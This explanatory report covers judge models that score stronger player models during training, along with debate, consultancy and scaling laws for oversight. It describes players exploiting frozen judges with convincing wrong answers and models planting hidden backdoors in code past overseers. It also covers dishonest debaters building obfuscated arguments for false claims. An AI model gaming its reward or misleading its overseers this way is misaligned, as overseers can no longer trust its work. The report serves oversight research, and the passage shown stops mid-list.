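# When AI players outperform the model that judges them

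## How a judge model rewards players, and what happens when they overtake it

A judge model is a language model that scores the outputs of other language models, called players, which are trained with those scores as the reward. Developers use judge models when no program can check an answer and human graders would be too slow or too expensive. Once the players are more capable than the judge, the judge has to score work that it could not have produced, and a player may get a high score more easily with a convincing answer than with a correct one. Researchers disagree about how serious this problem is and whether the difference in ability causes it.

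### Self-play and open-ended tasks

Self-play is a form of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) defines it as a model improving by interacting with copies of itself or with other models that evolve alongside it. The method produced superhuman players of Go and poker, where the rules determine who has won. Most language tasks have no such rule, so self-play for language models developed around questions that a program can mark. *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) lists how earlier systems marked answers. Some matched the text of a short answer, some compared numbers, and one ran code. In several of these systems, one copy of the model invents problems and another solves them.

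Checkable questions leave out much of what people want from language models. A research summary or a travel plan has many acceptable versions, and skill at checkable questions does not carry over to such tasks by itself. In *Where and What to Reward* (2026), models trained on checked answers improved on checkable benchmarks but did much worse on open-ended ones than models trained with a learned reward. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post from Google DeepMind, argue that even coding is partly "fuzzy" in this sense, since passing tests doesn't establish that anyone can maintain the code. They add that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, far too much for people to grade at the speed that training needs.

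### One training step

SCOPE replaces the answer key with a judge model. A Challenger writes tasks based on a Wikipedia article, a Solver answers them by searching for documents, and the judge marks the answers. All three start as the same model. The judge is given the source article and the Solver is not, so the judge has an advantage unrelated to ability.

One step of the Solver's training begins when the Solver samples a group of answers to a single task. The judge has already turned the source article into a rubric, a list of specific criteria, and it now marks each answer yes or no on every criterion. The weighted share of yeses gives a score between 0 and 1. (SCOPE also rewards correct formatting and the use of search.) The training algorithm, GRPO or group relative policy optimization, then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

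Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Rᵢ is the reward of answer i, and Aᵢ is its "advantage". Suppose four answers earn 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.28, so the advantages are roughly +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The algorithm adjusts the Solver's weights to make the first answer more probable and the last less probable, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. If all four answers had earned the same score, every advantage would have been zero, and the judge's scores would not have changed the Solver's weights.

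This step never checks whether an answer is correct. If the answer that earned 0.9 is wrong, the update still makes that kind of wrong answer more common. The judge in SCOPE tended to score longer answers higher, so Kwan and colleagues had to add a length penalty. Without the penalty, one model's benchmark average fell from 37.7 to 32.8, whereas with it the average rose to 43.1. The full method still raised the averages of three different models by 5.4 to 10.4 points over three rounds, although the judge never changed. Another language model scored those benchmarks, so the gains are measured by a second judge's standard rather than against ground truth, the correct answer as settled without the judge.

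### Where the reward comes from

Training on a model's verdicts is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers. *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced human labels for harmful content with the judgments of a model following a short list of written principles. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of feedback. Human evaluators preferred the AI-feedback model's summaries to those of a baseline without reinforcement learning 71% of the time, and the human-feedback model's 73% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. The paper estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

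Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge with an automatic checker. The reward is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails, which is also the setting that *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) analyzes. Checkers exist only for some tasks, so developers combine them with judge models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) used rule-based checkers for code and logic, and for uncheckable tasks it used a model that compares each response with a fixed reference response. In experiments, researchers can also use RLVR to train one player on the true answers and estimate how well it would have done with a reward free of the judge's errors.

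In best-of-n, the player samples n answers, the judge scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score, without changing any weights. With a larger n, the samples are more likely to include a good answer, but also more likely to include a bad one that the judge scores highly. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found that this selection exposes the same weaknesses in a judge as training does. Best-of-n can therefore stand in for training and takes less compute, though it can only pick from answers that the player already produces occasionally.

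*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) distinguishes reference-based judges, which compare an answer with a known good one, from reference-free judges, which are given only the question and the answer. The experiments on exploitation mostly use reference-free judges.

Most of the evidence on players that outgrow their judge comes from frozen judges, whose weights stay the same while the players train. It may not apply to judges that are retrained as the players change. Lee and colleagues describe a reason to retrain: a reward model learns from the early player's outputs and goes "stale" as the player's outputs move away from those examples. Periodic retraining is a slow remedy. *SPELL* (2025) describes a system called Mutual-Taught in which the player and reward model take turns improving each other.

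### Counting the judge's errors

A judge that accepts or rejects answers should have a high true positive rate (the share of correct answers it accepts) and a low false positive rate (the share of wrong answers it accepts). Here is an invented example, with 100 answers from the same player before and after training.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted (TP) | 36 | 36 |
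| Correct but rejected (FN) | 4 | 4 |
| Wrong but accepted (FP) | 15 | 45 |
| Wrong and rejected (TN) | 45 | 15 |
| **Answers that are correct** | **40** | **40** |
| **Answers that the judge accepts** | **51** | **81** |
| True positive rate | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.64 | 0.19 |

The player is right 40 times out of 100 in both columns. What has changed is the character of its wrong answers, 30 more of which now get past the judge. Anyone who watched only the judge's approval would see a rise from 51 to 81 and might conclude that training was going well. Zhou gives the arithmetic behind this:

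approval = accuracy × true positive rate + (1 − accuracy) × false positive rate

With accuracy at 0.4, the first column works out as 0.36 + 0.15 and the second as 0.36 + 0.45. Under this formula, approval can exceed accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers, here 60 points, so a player that is nearly always right can seldom mislead the judge.

The Matthews correlation coefficient combines all four counts in one number:

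MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The coefficient is 1 for a judge that is always right, 0 for one whose verdicts have no correlation with the truth, and −1 for one that is always wrong. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the DeepMind post, treats a fall in this coefficient during training as the sign of exploitation. Unlike the false positive rate, the coefficient also reflects a judge starting to reject correct answers, which matters when one of the players earns its reward by attacking the other's work.

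Real training runs can look much like the invented one. Zhou trained a Qwen3 model on grade-school math problems, with the model judging its own answers. Approval rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy stayed near 0.20. The gap was this large in large part because Zhou suppressed the model's written reasoning to keep its accuracy low. In a run with reasoning switched on and a base accuracy of 0.84, the gap was only about 0.09.

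Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, found that accuracy fell in some runs. In one, a frozen judge with 3 billion parameters went from accepting 57% of a smaller player's answers to accepting 91%, while the share that was correct fell from 33% to 25%. In an example from another case, the player has to find how many pictures three children drew in total. It correctly works out that they drew 5, 8 and 28, but adds these up to 31 instead of 41, and a judge with 7 billion parameters accepts the answer. The error is an ordinary slip in a fluent solution, not a trick aimed at the judge. Exploitation did not require a player more capable than its judge in either study. Zhou's player and judge were the same model, and the judges in these two cases from Wang were larger than their players.

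### Debate, consultancy and proposer-critic play

So far the judge has worked alone with an answer. Several protocols change what it has to read before it decides.

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two players argue against each other and the judge picks the winner. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The hope is that the judge can follow an argument about an answer it could not have checked alone. In some versions the experimenters assign the sides, so one player may have to defend a wrong answer.

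In consultancy, a single player with no opponent argues for an answer, which may be right or wrong, and the judge decides whether to believe it. Researchers use consultancy mainly as a baseline for measuring how much the opponent contributes to a debate.

The proposer-critic format is a form of debate with unequal roles, in which the proposer gives an answer and the critic attacks or examines it. In longer versions, the proposer replies. In the version Kenton and colleagues trained, the judge votes eight times on each exchange. The proposer's reward is r, the share of votes it receives, and the critic's is 1 − r, before any penalties for length or format. A single model plays both roles under different prompts. After training, developers keep only the proposer's first answer, so the critic's purpose is to make the reward more accurate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may argue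 its side regardless of the merits, as a defense attorney would.

### Why players overtake their judges

The simplest reason a player overtakes its judge is that only the player trains. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, training updates a player with 4 billion parameters and leaves the judge fixed. A player can start out weaker than its judge and overtake it within the same run, as happened in DeepMind's debate-training experiment.

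Cost is another reason to use a smaller judge. A judge has to score every answer that the player samples, and even in Wang's small experiments that meant 64 answers per step for 150 steps or more, or close to 10,000 verdicts per run. A cheaper judge sometimes does the job about as well. *QUBRIC* (2026) found a judge with 32 billion parameters competitive with one of 235 billion and with a leading proprietary model. It attributes this to training on rubrics depending more on how reliably the judge applies a given rubric than on the judge's general ability. A small judge may therefore be enough, provided someone supplies a good rubric.

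A judge also has to exist before the model it scores, so it often belongs to the previous generation. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes using the older Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to score the new models' responses during part of the last stage of training. The older model scores 18.9% on AIME 2024, a competition exam for strong high-school students, while the largest Qwen3 model had reached 85.1% in an earlier stage, before the older model began to score it. Qwen3's developers gave the judge a reference answer for each question it scored, which makes judging far easier. For questions without a reference answer, they trained a separate reward model on human preferences. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect the pattern to continue, with each generation of AI systems supplying the reward for the next.

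### Four views of the gap

Supporters of debate expect a weaker judge to keep up, because an opponent as capable as the proposer will point out flaws that the judge would have missed. Brown-Cohen and Kenton hypothesize that strong optimization against any fixed source of reward will find its flaws unless something in the training prevents it. Pessimists conclude from this hypothesis that players will inevitably exploit a weaker judge. On what Wang calls the judge account, how fast and how deeply players exploit a judge depends more on the errors it already makes than on the gap between judge and player. Research on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels and outperforms it, suggests that a player can improve under a weaker judge because imperfect labels are enough to bring out abilities the player already has.

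## How the gap between judge and players is measured

Researchers have measured the gap between a judge and a player in several ways, and the results can differ even on which model is ahead. All four views nevertheless assume that the gap has a definite size. A claim about whether exploitation grows with the gap holds only for the measure used.

### Counting parameters

The easiest way to measure the gap is by size, dividing the judge's number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) by the player's. Researchers can calculate this ratio before running an experiment. Wang's study combined two players with eight judges in 12 pairings, with ratios from 0.39 to 16.4.

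Model size is a fair guide to judging ability within one family of models but a poor one across families, because developers train their models on different data and by different methods. Wang's larger Qwen2.5 judges were better than the smaller ones at telling right answers from wrong ones. But a Qwen judge with 3 billion parameters did as well as a Llama judge with 8 billion, and clearly better than a Llama judge of its own size.

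A model's parameter count can be ambiguous. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters in total but uses only about 3 billion of them for each word it processes, and either number could be used in the size ratio between judge and player. Many commercial models have no published count. Kenton and colleagues, for example, describe their Gemini judge only as smaller than their player.

### Comparing solve rates

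A more direct method is to give the judge and the player the same problems and compare how many each one solves. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a theoretical paper about two models that advise a judge, builds this idea into its assumptions. Each model i has a capability κᵢ, and its accuracy when it works alone is

Accᵢ = f(κᵢ)

where f is an increasing function that is the same for every model. Ranking models by solve rate then also ranks them by capability. The paper's weaker assumption is that the judge is less capable than the better of its two advisers, and its stronger assumption is that the judge is less capable than both.

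*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses solve rates to describe five pairings of a stronger player with a weaker judge. Three pairings worked on 976 programming-contest problems. The other two worked on the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. The table below lists these pairings alongside two of Wang's, which worked on grade-school math. The size ratios for the programming pairings come from the models' names.

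| Player | Judge | Judge's size ÷ player's | Player solves | Judge solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned (math) | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.39 | 61.0% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned (math) | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 1.0 | 61.0% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (programming) | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.29 | 73.7% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B (programming) | Qwen3-4B | 0.11 | 65.2% | 52.0% |
| gpt-oss-120B (programming) | gpt-oss-20B | 0.17 | 67.7% | 59.0% |
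| Gemini 3.1 Pro (puzzles) | Gemini 3 Flash | unpublished | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (puzzles) | Claude Opus 4.5 | unpublished | 60.5% | 28.8% |

The gap in solve rate between judge and player doesn't grow in step with the gap in size. The judge in the top row has well under half its player's parameters, yet it solves almost as many problems. The 2.5-point difference is five problems out of 200, too few to say which model is better at math. In the programming pairings, gpt-oss-120B is six times the size of its judge and Qwen3.5-122B about three and a half times, but both players lead by just under 9 points. Gemini 3 Flash solved one puzzle in eight and judged a player that solved five in eight.

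The gap in solve rates depends heavily on the problems. It shrinks toward zero if the problems are easy for both models or too hard for either, even if the models would differ on other problems. The gap also depends on how the player produces its answers. Wang's smaller player solved 33% of held-out problems when it always chose the most probable next word. Early in training, when it sampled words according to their probabilities, it solved about 22% of the training problems. The two figures come from different problems as well as different sampling methods, but the lower one is arguably the relevant one because the reward in training comes from sampled answers.

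A more basic difficulty is that judging is a different task from solving. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, which is why people hope a weaker judge can work. But this advantage can disappear when the judge must decide only whether the final answer is correct, as Kenton and colleagues instructed theirs to do. A flawed solution sometimes ends in the right number, so a judge that spots a mistake in the reasoning still can't confidently reject the answer. It may then have to solve the problem itself, which makes its solve rate relevant.

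### Telling right answers from wrong ones

The judge's skill at marking is closer to what training depends on. Wang measured it with the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the judge's true positive rate against its false positive rate at every possible threshold for accepting an answer. The AUC equals the probability that the judge gives a higher score to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. A judge that scores at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a judge that scores every correct answer above every wrong one has an AUC of 1.

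Suppose a judge gives three correct answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong answers the scores 0.6 and 0.2. Each correct answer can be paired with each wrong one, which gives six pairs. The correct answer has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Unlike the Matthews correlation coefficient, the AUC does not depend on the score threshold the experimenter chooses for accepting an answer.

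To turn this into a gap, Wang compared the judge's AUC with the player's accuracy, after converting both with the logit function:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. It is 0 when p is 0.5, about 2.2 when p is 0.9, and about −2.2 when p is 0.1. Near the ends of the scale it magnifies small differences: moving from 0.98 to 0.99 counts for about as much as moving from 0.50 to 0.67. The gap is then

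gap = logit(judge's AUC) − logit(player's accuracy)

and a positive value means that the judge is ahead. One of Wang's pairings put a judge with 3 billion parameters and an AUC of 0.844 over a player with half a billion parameters and an accuracy of 0.33:

logit(0.844) = ln(0.844 / 0.156) = 1.69

logit(0.33) = ln(0.33 / 0.67) = −0.71

gap = 1.69 − (−0.71) = 2.40

A second pairing had a better judge, with an AUC of 0.873, but a much better player, with an accuracy of 0.61, so the gap was only 1.49. Because the better judge has the smaller lead over its player in pairings like these, Wang could test whether the pace of exploitation depends on the judge's quality or on the gap.

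However, the formula subtracts quantities with different chance levels. Random scoring gives a judge an AUC of 0.5, while random guessing on a math problem gives a player an accuracy near 0. A judge with no skill would have a logit of 0, which is 0.71 higher than the logit of the player that solves 33%. A positive gap therefore doesn't establish that the judge could do the player's work, or even that it judges well. The difference between two gaps is easier to interpret than whether a single gap is positive or negative.

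The three measures give different results for the small Qwen3 judge in the top row of the table. Its AUC of 0.702 puts it about 0.41 ahead of its player by Wang's formula. But it has far fewer parameters than the player, and their solve rates are about equal.

A judge's AUC also depends on which player's answers it scores. Wang tested four judges on the answers of both players, and all four had a lower AUC on the larger player's answers. The Llama judge with 3 billion parameters had an AUC of 0.762 on the smaller player's answers and 0.697 on the larger player's. Perhaps a better player's mistakes look more like correct work. An AUC that pools answers to many problems can also mislead, because a judge can raise it just by giving higher scores to answers to easy problems, which are more often correct. That skill doesn't help training with GRPO, which compares only answers to the same problem.

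Wang's player term takes only two values, one for each player. Among pairings with the same player, the gap and the judge's AUC rise and fall together exactly, so their effects are hard to separate. Wang could have used the judges' own solve rates instead, but recorded them for only two of the eight judges.

### The critic's margin over the judge

When a critic takes part, the judge's weakness may matter less than how much the critic can add. Elasky and colleagues measured this by comparing the critic's score with the judge's. Before any arguments began, they asked the critic whether it agreed with the proposer's answer, and scored its verdicts against the truth. They scored the judge in the same way when it had read only the problem and the proposed answer.

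Their score is macro-F1. For correct answers, F1 is

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

with the same counts as in the Matthews coefficient. The F1 for wrong answers swaps the roles, so that it rewards rejecting them, and macro-F1 is the plain average of both values. The averaging matters when most answers fall on one side. If 80 answers in 100 are correct and a judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is a respectable 80%. Its F1 is 0.89 for correct answers but 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.44.

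In the five pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested, the critic's margin over the judge predicted where debate would help. The judge's general ability did not, and neither did the generator-verifier gap, which compares one model's skill at producing answers with the same model's skill at checking them.

A large margin means the critic can give the judge useful information, but it doesn't guarantee that the judge will check the critic's claims or follow them. Measuring the margin also requires verdicts that reflect how well the critic can tell right answers from wrong ones, and training can make those verdicts unreliable. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the critic often conceded early in training that the proposer was right, but rarely did so later because it was rewarded for winning. Its later verdicts therefore no longer measured that ability.

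### Ratings for overseer and overseen

Comparing one judge with one player does little to predict what happens when both improve. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) studies that question using Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The paper treats oversight as a game between a Guard, the model that oversees, and a Houdini, the model that tries to get past it. Each model gets a separate rating for each role because it may be better at catching deception than at practicing it, or the reverse.

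If the overseer has rating E_G and the model it oversees has rating E_H, the overseer's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G) / 400))

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent has a 50% chance of winning. That chance falls to 36% when the overseer is 100 points behind, 24% at 200 points, about 9% (1/(1 + 10)) at 400 points, and 1% at 800 points.

Wang's gap of 2.40 logits can't be read as a rating advantage, because it doesn't come from the results of any contest. Elo is also a logit scale, with 400 points corresponding to a difference of about 2.3 logits, and a rating advantage of 2.40 logits would mean that the judge wins 11 games out of 12.

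Engels and colleagues had each overseer play each opponent many times and recorded the share of games it won. They then chose the ratings whose predicted win rates best matched the results. Only differences between ratings matter, since adding 100 points to every rating leaves the predictions unchanged. The method also assumes that one number can describe a model's skill in each role, so no set of ratings can fit results in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A.

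#### From general ability to skill at the game

Engels and colleagues then related each model's rating at the game to its general ability, which they measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena. This website also produces Elo ratings, based on people's votes for the better of two models' answers. The blog version of *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* lists the models they tested, from Llama 3.2 3B at 1103 points to a version of ChatGPT-4o at 1377. Arena votes reflect what people like as well as what models can do, and Engels and colleagues suspect this is why a few models played worse than expected from their Arena ratings.

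They expect the relation between general ability g and skill at the game E(g) to be flat, then rising, then flat again:

- E(g) = E₁ if g is at or below a threshold g₁
- E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁) if g is between g₁ and g₂
- E(g) = E₂ if g is at or above g₂

Below g₁, a model can't really play, and slightly more general ability doesn't help, just as a slightly cleverer toddler who doesn't know the legal moves in chess still loses every game. Between the thresholds, each extra point of general ability adds α points of skill at the game. Above g₂, more general ability adds no skill, as in tic-tac-toe, where two perfect players always draw. Engels and colleagues call this shape a "Double ReLU" because it is the difference between two ReLU functions, each of which is zero up to a point and then rises in a straight line.

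The first test of the idea used a game unrelated to oversight. Two players take turns counting upward, each naming between one and four numbers, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The models wrote programs to play it. Ratings rose with general ability among middling models but were flat among weak and strong ones. Strong models' ratings levelled off higher for the first player than for the second, as expected, because a perfect first player always wins.

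The curve implies that the same gap in general ability can produce very different gaps at the game. If both models are above g₂, further differences in general ability don't affect the result. On the rising part, the effect of general ability depends on each model's slope. Suppose the overseer and opponent start with equal ratings at an invented game, where the overseer's slope is 0.5 and the opponent's is 1.5. If both gain 200 points of general ability, the overseer's rating at the game rises by 100 and the opponent's by 300. The gap in general ability hasn't changed, but the overseer's chance of winning has dropped from 50% to 24%.

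#### The fitted slopes

Engels and colleagues applied the method to four oversight games: Debate, Mafia, Backdoor Code and Wargames.

| Game | Overseer's rating as general ability rises | Overseen model's rating as general ability rises |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Nearly flat |
| Mafia | Rises, more steeply than the overseen model's | Rises |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply, from a lower start |
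| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat |

Debate ran for three rounds with assigned sides. The judge played the overseer, and the debaters played the model being overseen. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges had higher ratings, but more capable debaters did no better. The pattern was similar on two of the other three question sets, although the results on one were noisy. On the fourth, BoolQ, ratings changed little with capability for either role. The experiment used only 20 questions from each set.

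Engels and colleagues call the result promising because it suggests that a judge can stay effective against very persuasive debaters. But the line is flat partly because of how they set up the game. Each result pairs one judge model with one debater model, which argues for both the right answer and the wrong one. When that model improves, it argues better for both answers, and the two gains tend to cancel out. A better debater might still mislead the judge if its opponent were weaker or absent.

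The rise in judges' ratings with general ability also has more than one explanation. A more capable judge is more likely to know the answer to a TruthfulQA question before the debate starts. If judges relied only on what they already knew, their ratings would rise with general ability and the debaters' would stay flat, as in the results. The slopes alone can't show whether the stronger judges followed the arguments well or already knew the answers.

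A rating can mix different skills, as it does in Backdoor Code, where the overseen model has to plant a hidden flaw in a program without breaking it. More capable models won more often, but Engels and colleagues found that the whole advantage came from producing flaws that worked. Once a flaw worked, the more capable models were no better at getting it past a given overseer. The steep slope in the table therefore measures programming skill more than deception.

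The ratings also span only 274 Arena points from the weakest model to the strongest, so any prediction for an overseer 400 points behind, including those for chains of several overseers, extends the fitted lines beyond the data. All the models acted deceptively because they were prompted to, and Engels and colleagues accept that models trained to deceive might do it better.

### Gaps made on purpose

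Experimenters can create the gap they want by handicapping one model, rather than finding two that already differ by the right amount.

One method is to hide a text from the judge. In debates based on QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages, the debaters typically read the passage and the judge doesn't. This creates a gap in information rather than ability. The judge can't work out the answer by thinking harder, but a debater can supply what is missing by quoting the passage. Elasky and colleagues note that in earlier experiments debate had a clear advantage over consultancy when the passage was hidden, and a smaller one when the judge could read it. Some of the benefit seems to have come from giving the judge evidence rather than from better checking. Results with hidden texts may therefore overstate how much debate helps a judge that has all the information and still can't follow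 the work.

Another method is to limit how much the judge can reason. Kenton and colleagues ran part of their experiment with a judge that could not write out its reasoning before deciding and had to keep its reply under 50 words, to make it unlikely that it could solve the problems itself. This limit does not reduce the judge's knowledge. A smaller model may lack knowledge as well, so the two may make different mistakes even if they solve the same share of problems. All of Wang's judges worked under a similar limit, since they answered with a single yes or no.

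Researchers can also handicap the player. Kenton and colleagues describe a parallel experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), whose player could already solve nearly all of its math problems. Wells and colleagues capped the player's hidden reasoning at 768 tokens (words or parts of words), which Kenton and colleagues think was probably meant to leave it something to learn. A player limited in this way is more capable than its starting solve rate suggests.

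Kenton and colleagues point out that even their ordinary judge and player have similar designs and training data. People overseeing a far more capable system would differ from it in many more ways, and might fail in ways that no experiment with two related models can reproduce. Such experiments are closer to a form of oversight in which each generation of models judges the next.

### A gap that moves during training

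Every measure so far describes the models at one moment, but the player changes during training. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge solved 65.6% of the training problems and 66.7% of the held-out ones. The player began slightly below that level and soon passed it. When they trained the same player on the true answers instead of the judge's verdicts, it reached about 77% on held-out problems, about 10 points above the judge. Anyone who compared solve rates before training would have concluded that the judge was the stronger model, because that comparison leaves out the ability that training could still bring out in the player.

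The judge's side of the gap also changes as the player trains, even when the judge's weights are frozen. Its solve rate stays the same, but its skill at marking depends on the answers it receives, and training changes those answers. Without a critic, the Matthews coefficient of Kenton and colleagues' frozen judge fell steadily. The judge's written verdicts also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

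A measure that compares the starting judge with the current player can even move in the wrong direction. In one of Wang's pairings, the player's accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.09 while the judge came to accept almost everything the player wrote. If the judge's AUC is held at its starting value of 0.74, the judge's calculated lead grows from 1.76 to about 3.4 over the same period. Recomputing the AUC on the player's latest answers would correct this, but only on tasks where the experimenter has an answer key.

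## The case that adversarial debate lets a weaker judge keep up

Supporters of debate accept that the judge will fall behind the players, but argue that it can still reward the right answers, because a judge that can't check a whole answer may be able to check the one step on which two strong players disagree. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) made the original argument with a human judge in mind. The argument rests on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the paper presents as a hypothesis to test in each setting.

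### The game

In the original game, each player chooses its own answer. Both may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a false answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.

The simplest version has one answer and one critique. Let J(a, c) be 1 if the judge sides with the proposer after reading answer a and critique c, and 0 if it sides with the critic. The proposer looks for the answer that achieves

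max over a of [ min over c of J(a, c) ]

The inner minimum represents the critic's best move, so the proposer needs an answer that survives the strongest critique. An answer that sounds convincing on its own doesn't help the proposer if some critique would show the judge its flaws.

Irving and colleagues illustrate longer debates with a choice of vacation. One player proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first player replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never considers every destination or all their merits. But if both players always make their best available reply, the one line of argument they follow is evidence about all the lines they left out. Similarly, a novice at Go who can't evaluate a professional's moves can still read the final score.

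The two players can be copies of one model, so training that improves the proposer also improves the critic. The judge then gets better help as its task gets harder. Irving and colleagues warn that this depends on the players being evenly matched, since a much stronger player might tell lies that its opponent can't refute.

### Narrowing a calculation to one line

One example is counting prime numbers. In a small version, the proposer says there are 19 primes below 64, when there are 18. The rules require the proposer to split the range in half and give counts for the two halves that add up to its total. If the total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too. The critic picks a half whose count is wrong, and the proposer has to split that half in the same way.

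| Range in dispute | Proposer's count | Proposer's counts for the two halves | True counts for the two halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | 19 | 11 and 8 | 11 and 7 |
| 32–63 | 8 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 3 |
| 48–63 | 4 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 2 |
| 56–63 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| 60–63 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| 62–63 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

The proposer is left claiming that 63 is prime. The judge divides 63 by 3 and rules for the critic, having checked six additions and one number. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a range of about a million numbers takes 20 rounds. If the proposer had answered 18, it would have won, because every count the critic could dispute would have been right. The method works only if the critic can tell in every round which half is wrong.

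Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two players saw the whole image and took turns revealing a total of six pixels to a judge. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when the players chose them. Accuracy with player-chosen pixels fell to 74.4% if the liar didn't have to commit to one wrong digit in advance.

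This judge lacked information rather than ability, and neither player could show it a false pixel, so the experiment left out much of what makes it possible to lie in words. Even so, the liar found it particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9.

### The analogy with complexity theory

To see how far the idea could go, Irving and colleagues replaced the judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They asked which yes-or-no questions q the algorithm could settle with different amounts of help. In the table, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

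| What the players supply | The answer is yes if | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | H(q) = 1 | P |
| An answer | ∃x such that H(q, x) = 1 | NP |
| An answer and a critique | ∃x ∀y, H(q, x, y) = 1 | Σ₂P |
| A polynomial number of alternating moves | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ …, H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1 | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. Examples include counting primes and finding perfect play in a board game of limited length. The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate gives the right answer. The proof is two sentences long because a textbook result already puts every PSPACE problem into the form in the last row.

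The judge also has to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) counted the bits it needs. One player writes out the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and the other names one that it claims is wrong. With s operations, the judge needs at most log₂(s) + 3 bits: log₂(s) to identify the disputed operation, one for its claimed result and two for its inputs. For about a million operations, that is 23 bits.

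Both results assume players with unlimited computing power who always make the best move, and a judge that applies its algorithm without error. Irving and colleagues call the results analogies and don't expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE. The theorem shows that a weak judge need not limit what debate can reward, but it doesn't show that training will produce players good enough to take advantage of this.

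Computer scientists proved in 1992 that a single untrusted player, with no opponent, can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any PSPACE problem. But that proof requires a mathematically exact description of the task, and it fails if some steps consult a black box such as human judgment, while the debate theorem still holds. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) give this difference as the reason researchers turned to debate, but object that debate needs two equally able players, one of them truthful.

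They show that one player can be enough if the conclusion is robust, meaning that it would stay the same even if a small share ε of the black box's answers were wrong. The judge can then check a sample of the answers. In their most efficient protocol for robust tasks, the sample size grows in proportion to 1/ε. A sample isn't enough if the conclusion depends on every answer.

### Obfuscated arguments

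The main theoretical objection to debate came from Barnes and Christiano, who were trying to make it work. In 2020, their *Debate update* described debates between people about physics problems, with judges who had passed a test of critical reasoning but had missed at least one easy physics question. Dishonest debaters could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew the conclusion was false but not which step was wrong.

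Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is far harder. Suppose a dishonest proposer says the number is prime and splits this into two claims, that it has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. At least one claim must be false. In the prime-counting game, the critic won by naming the false half, but here it would have to factor the number to know which half is false.

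Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because the critic might convince the judge that factoring is harder than testing for primality. They worry more about a general recipe. To defend a false statement F, the proposer picks a related statement A that an honest player might also use and that has about a 50% chance of being true. It then makes two claims:

- A
- A implies F

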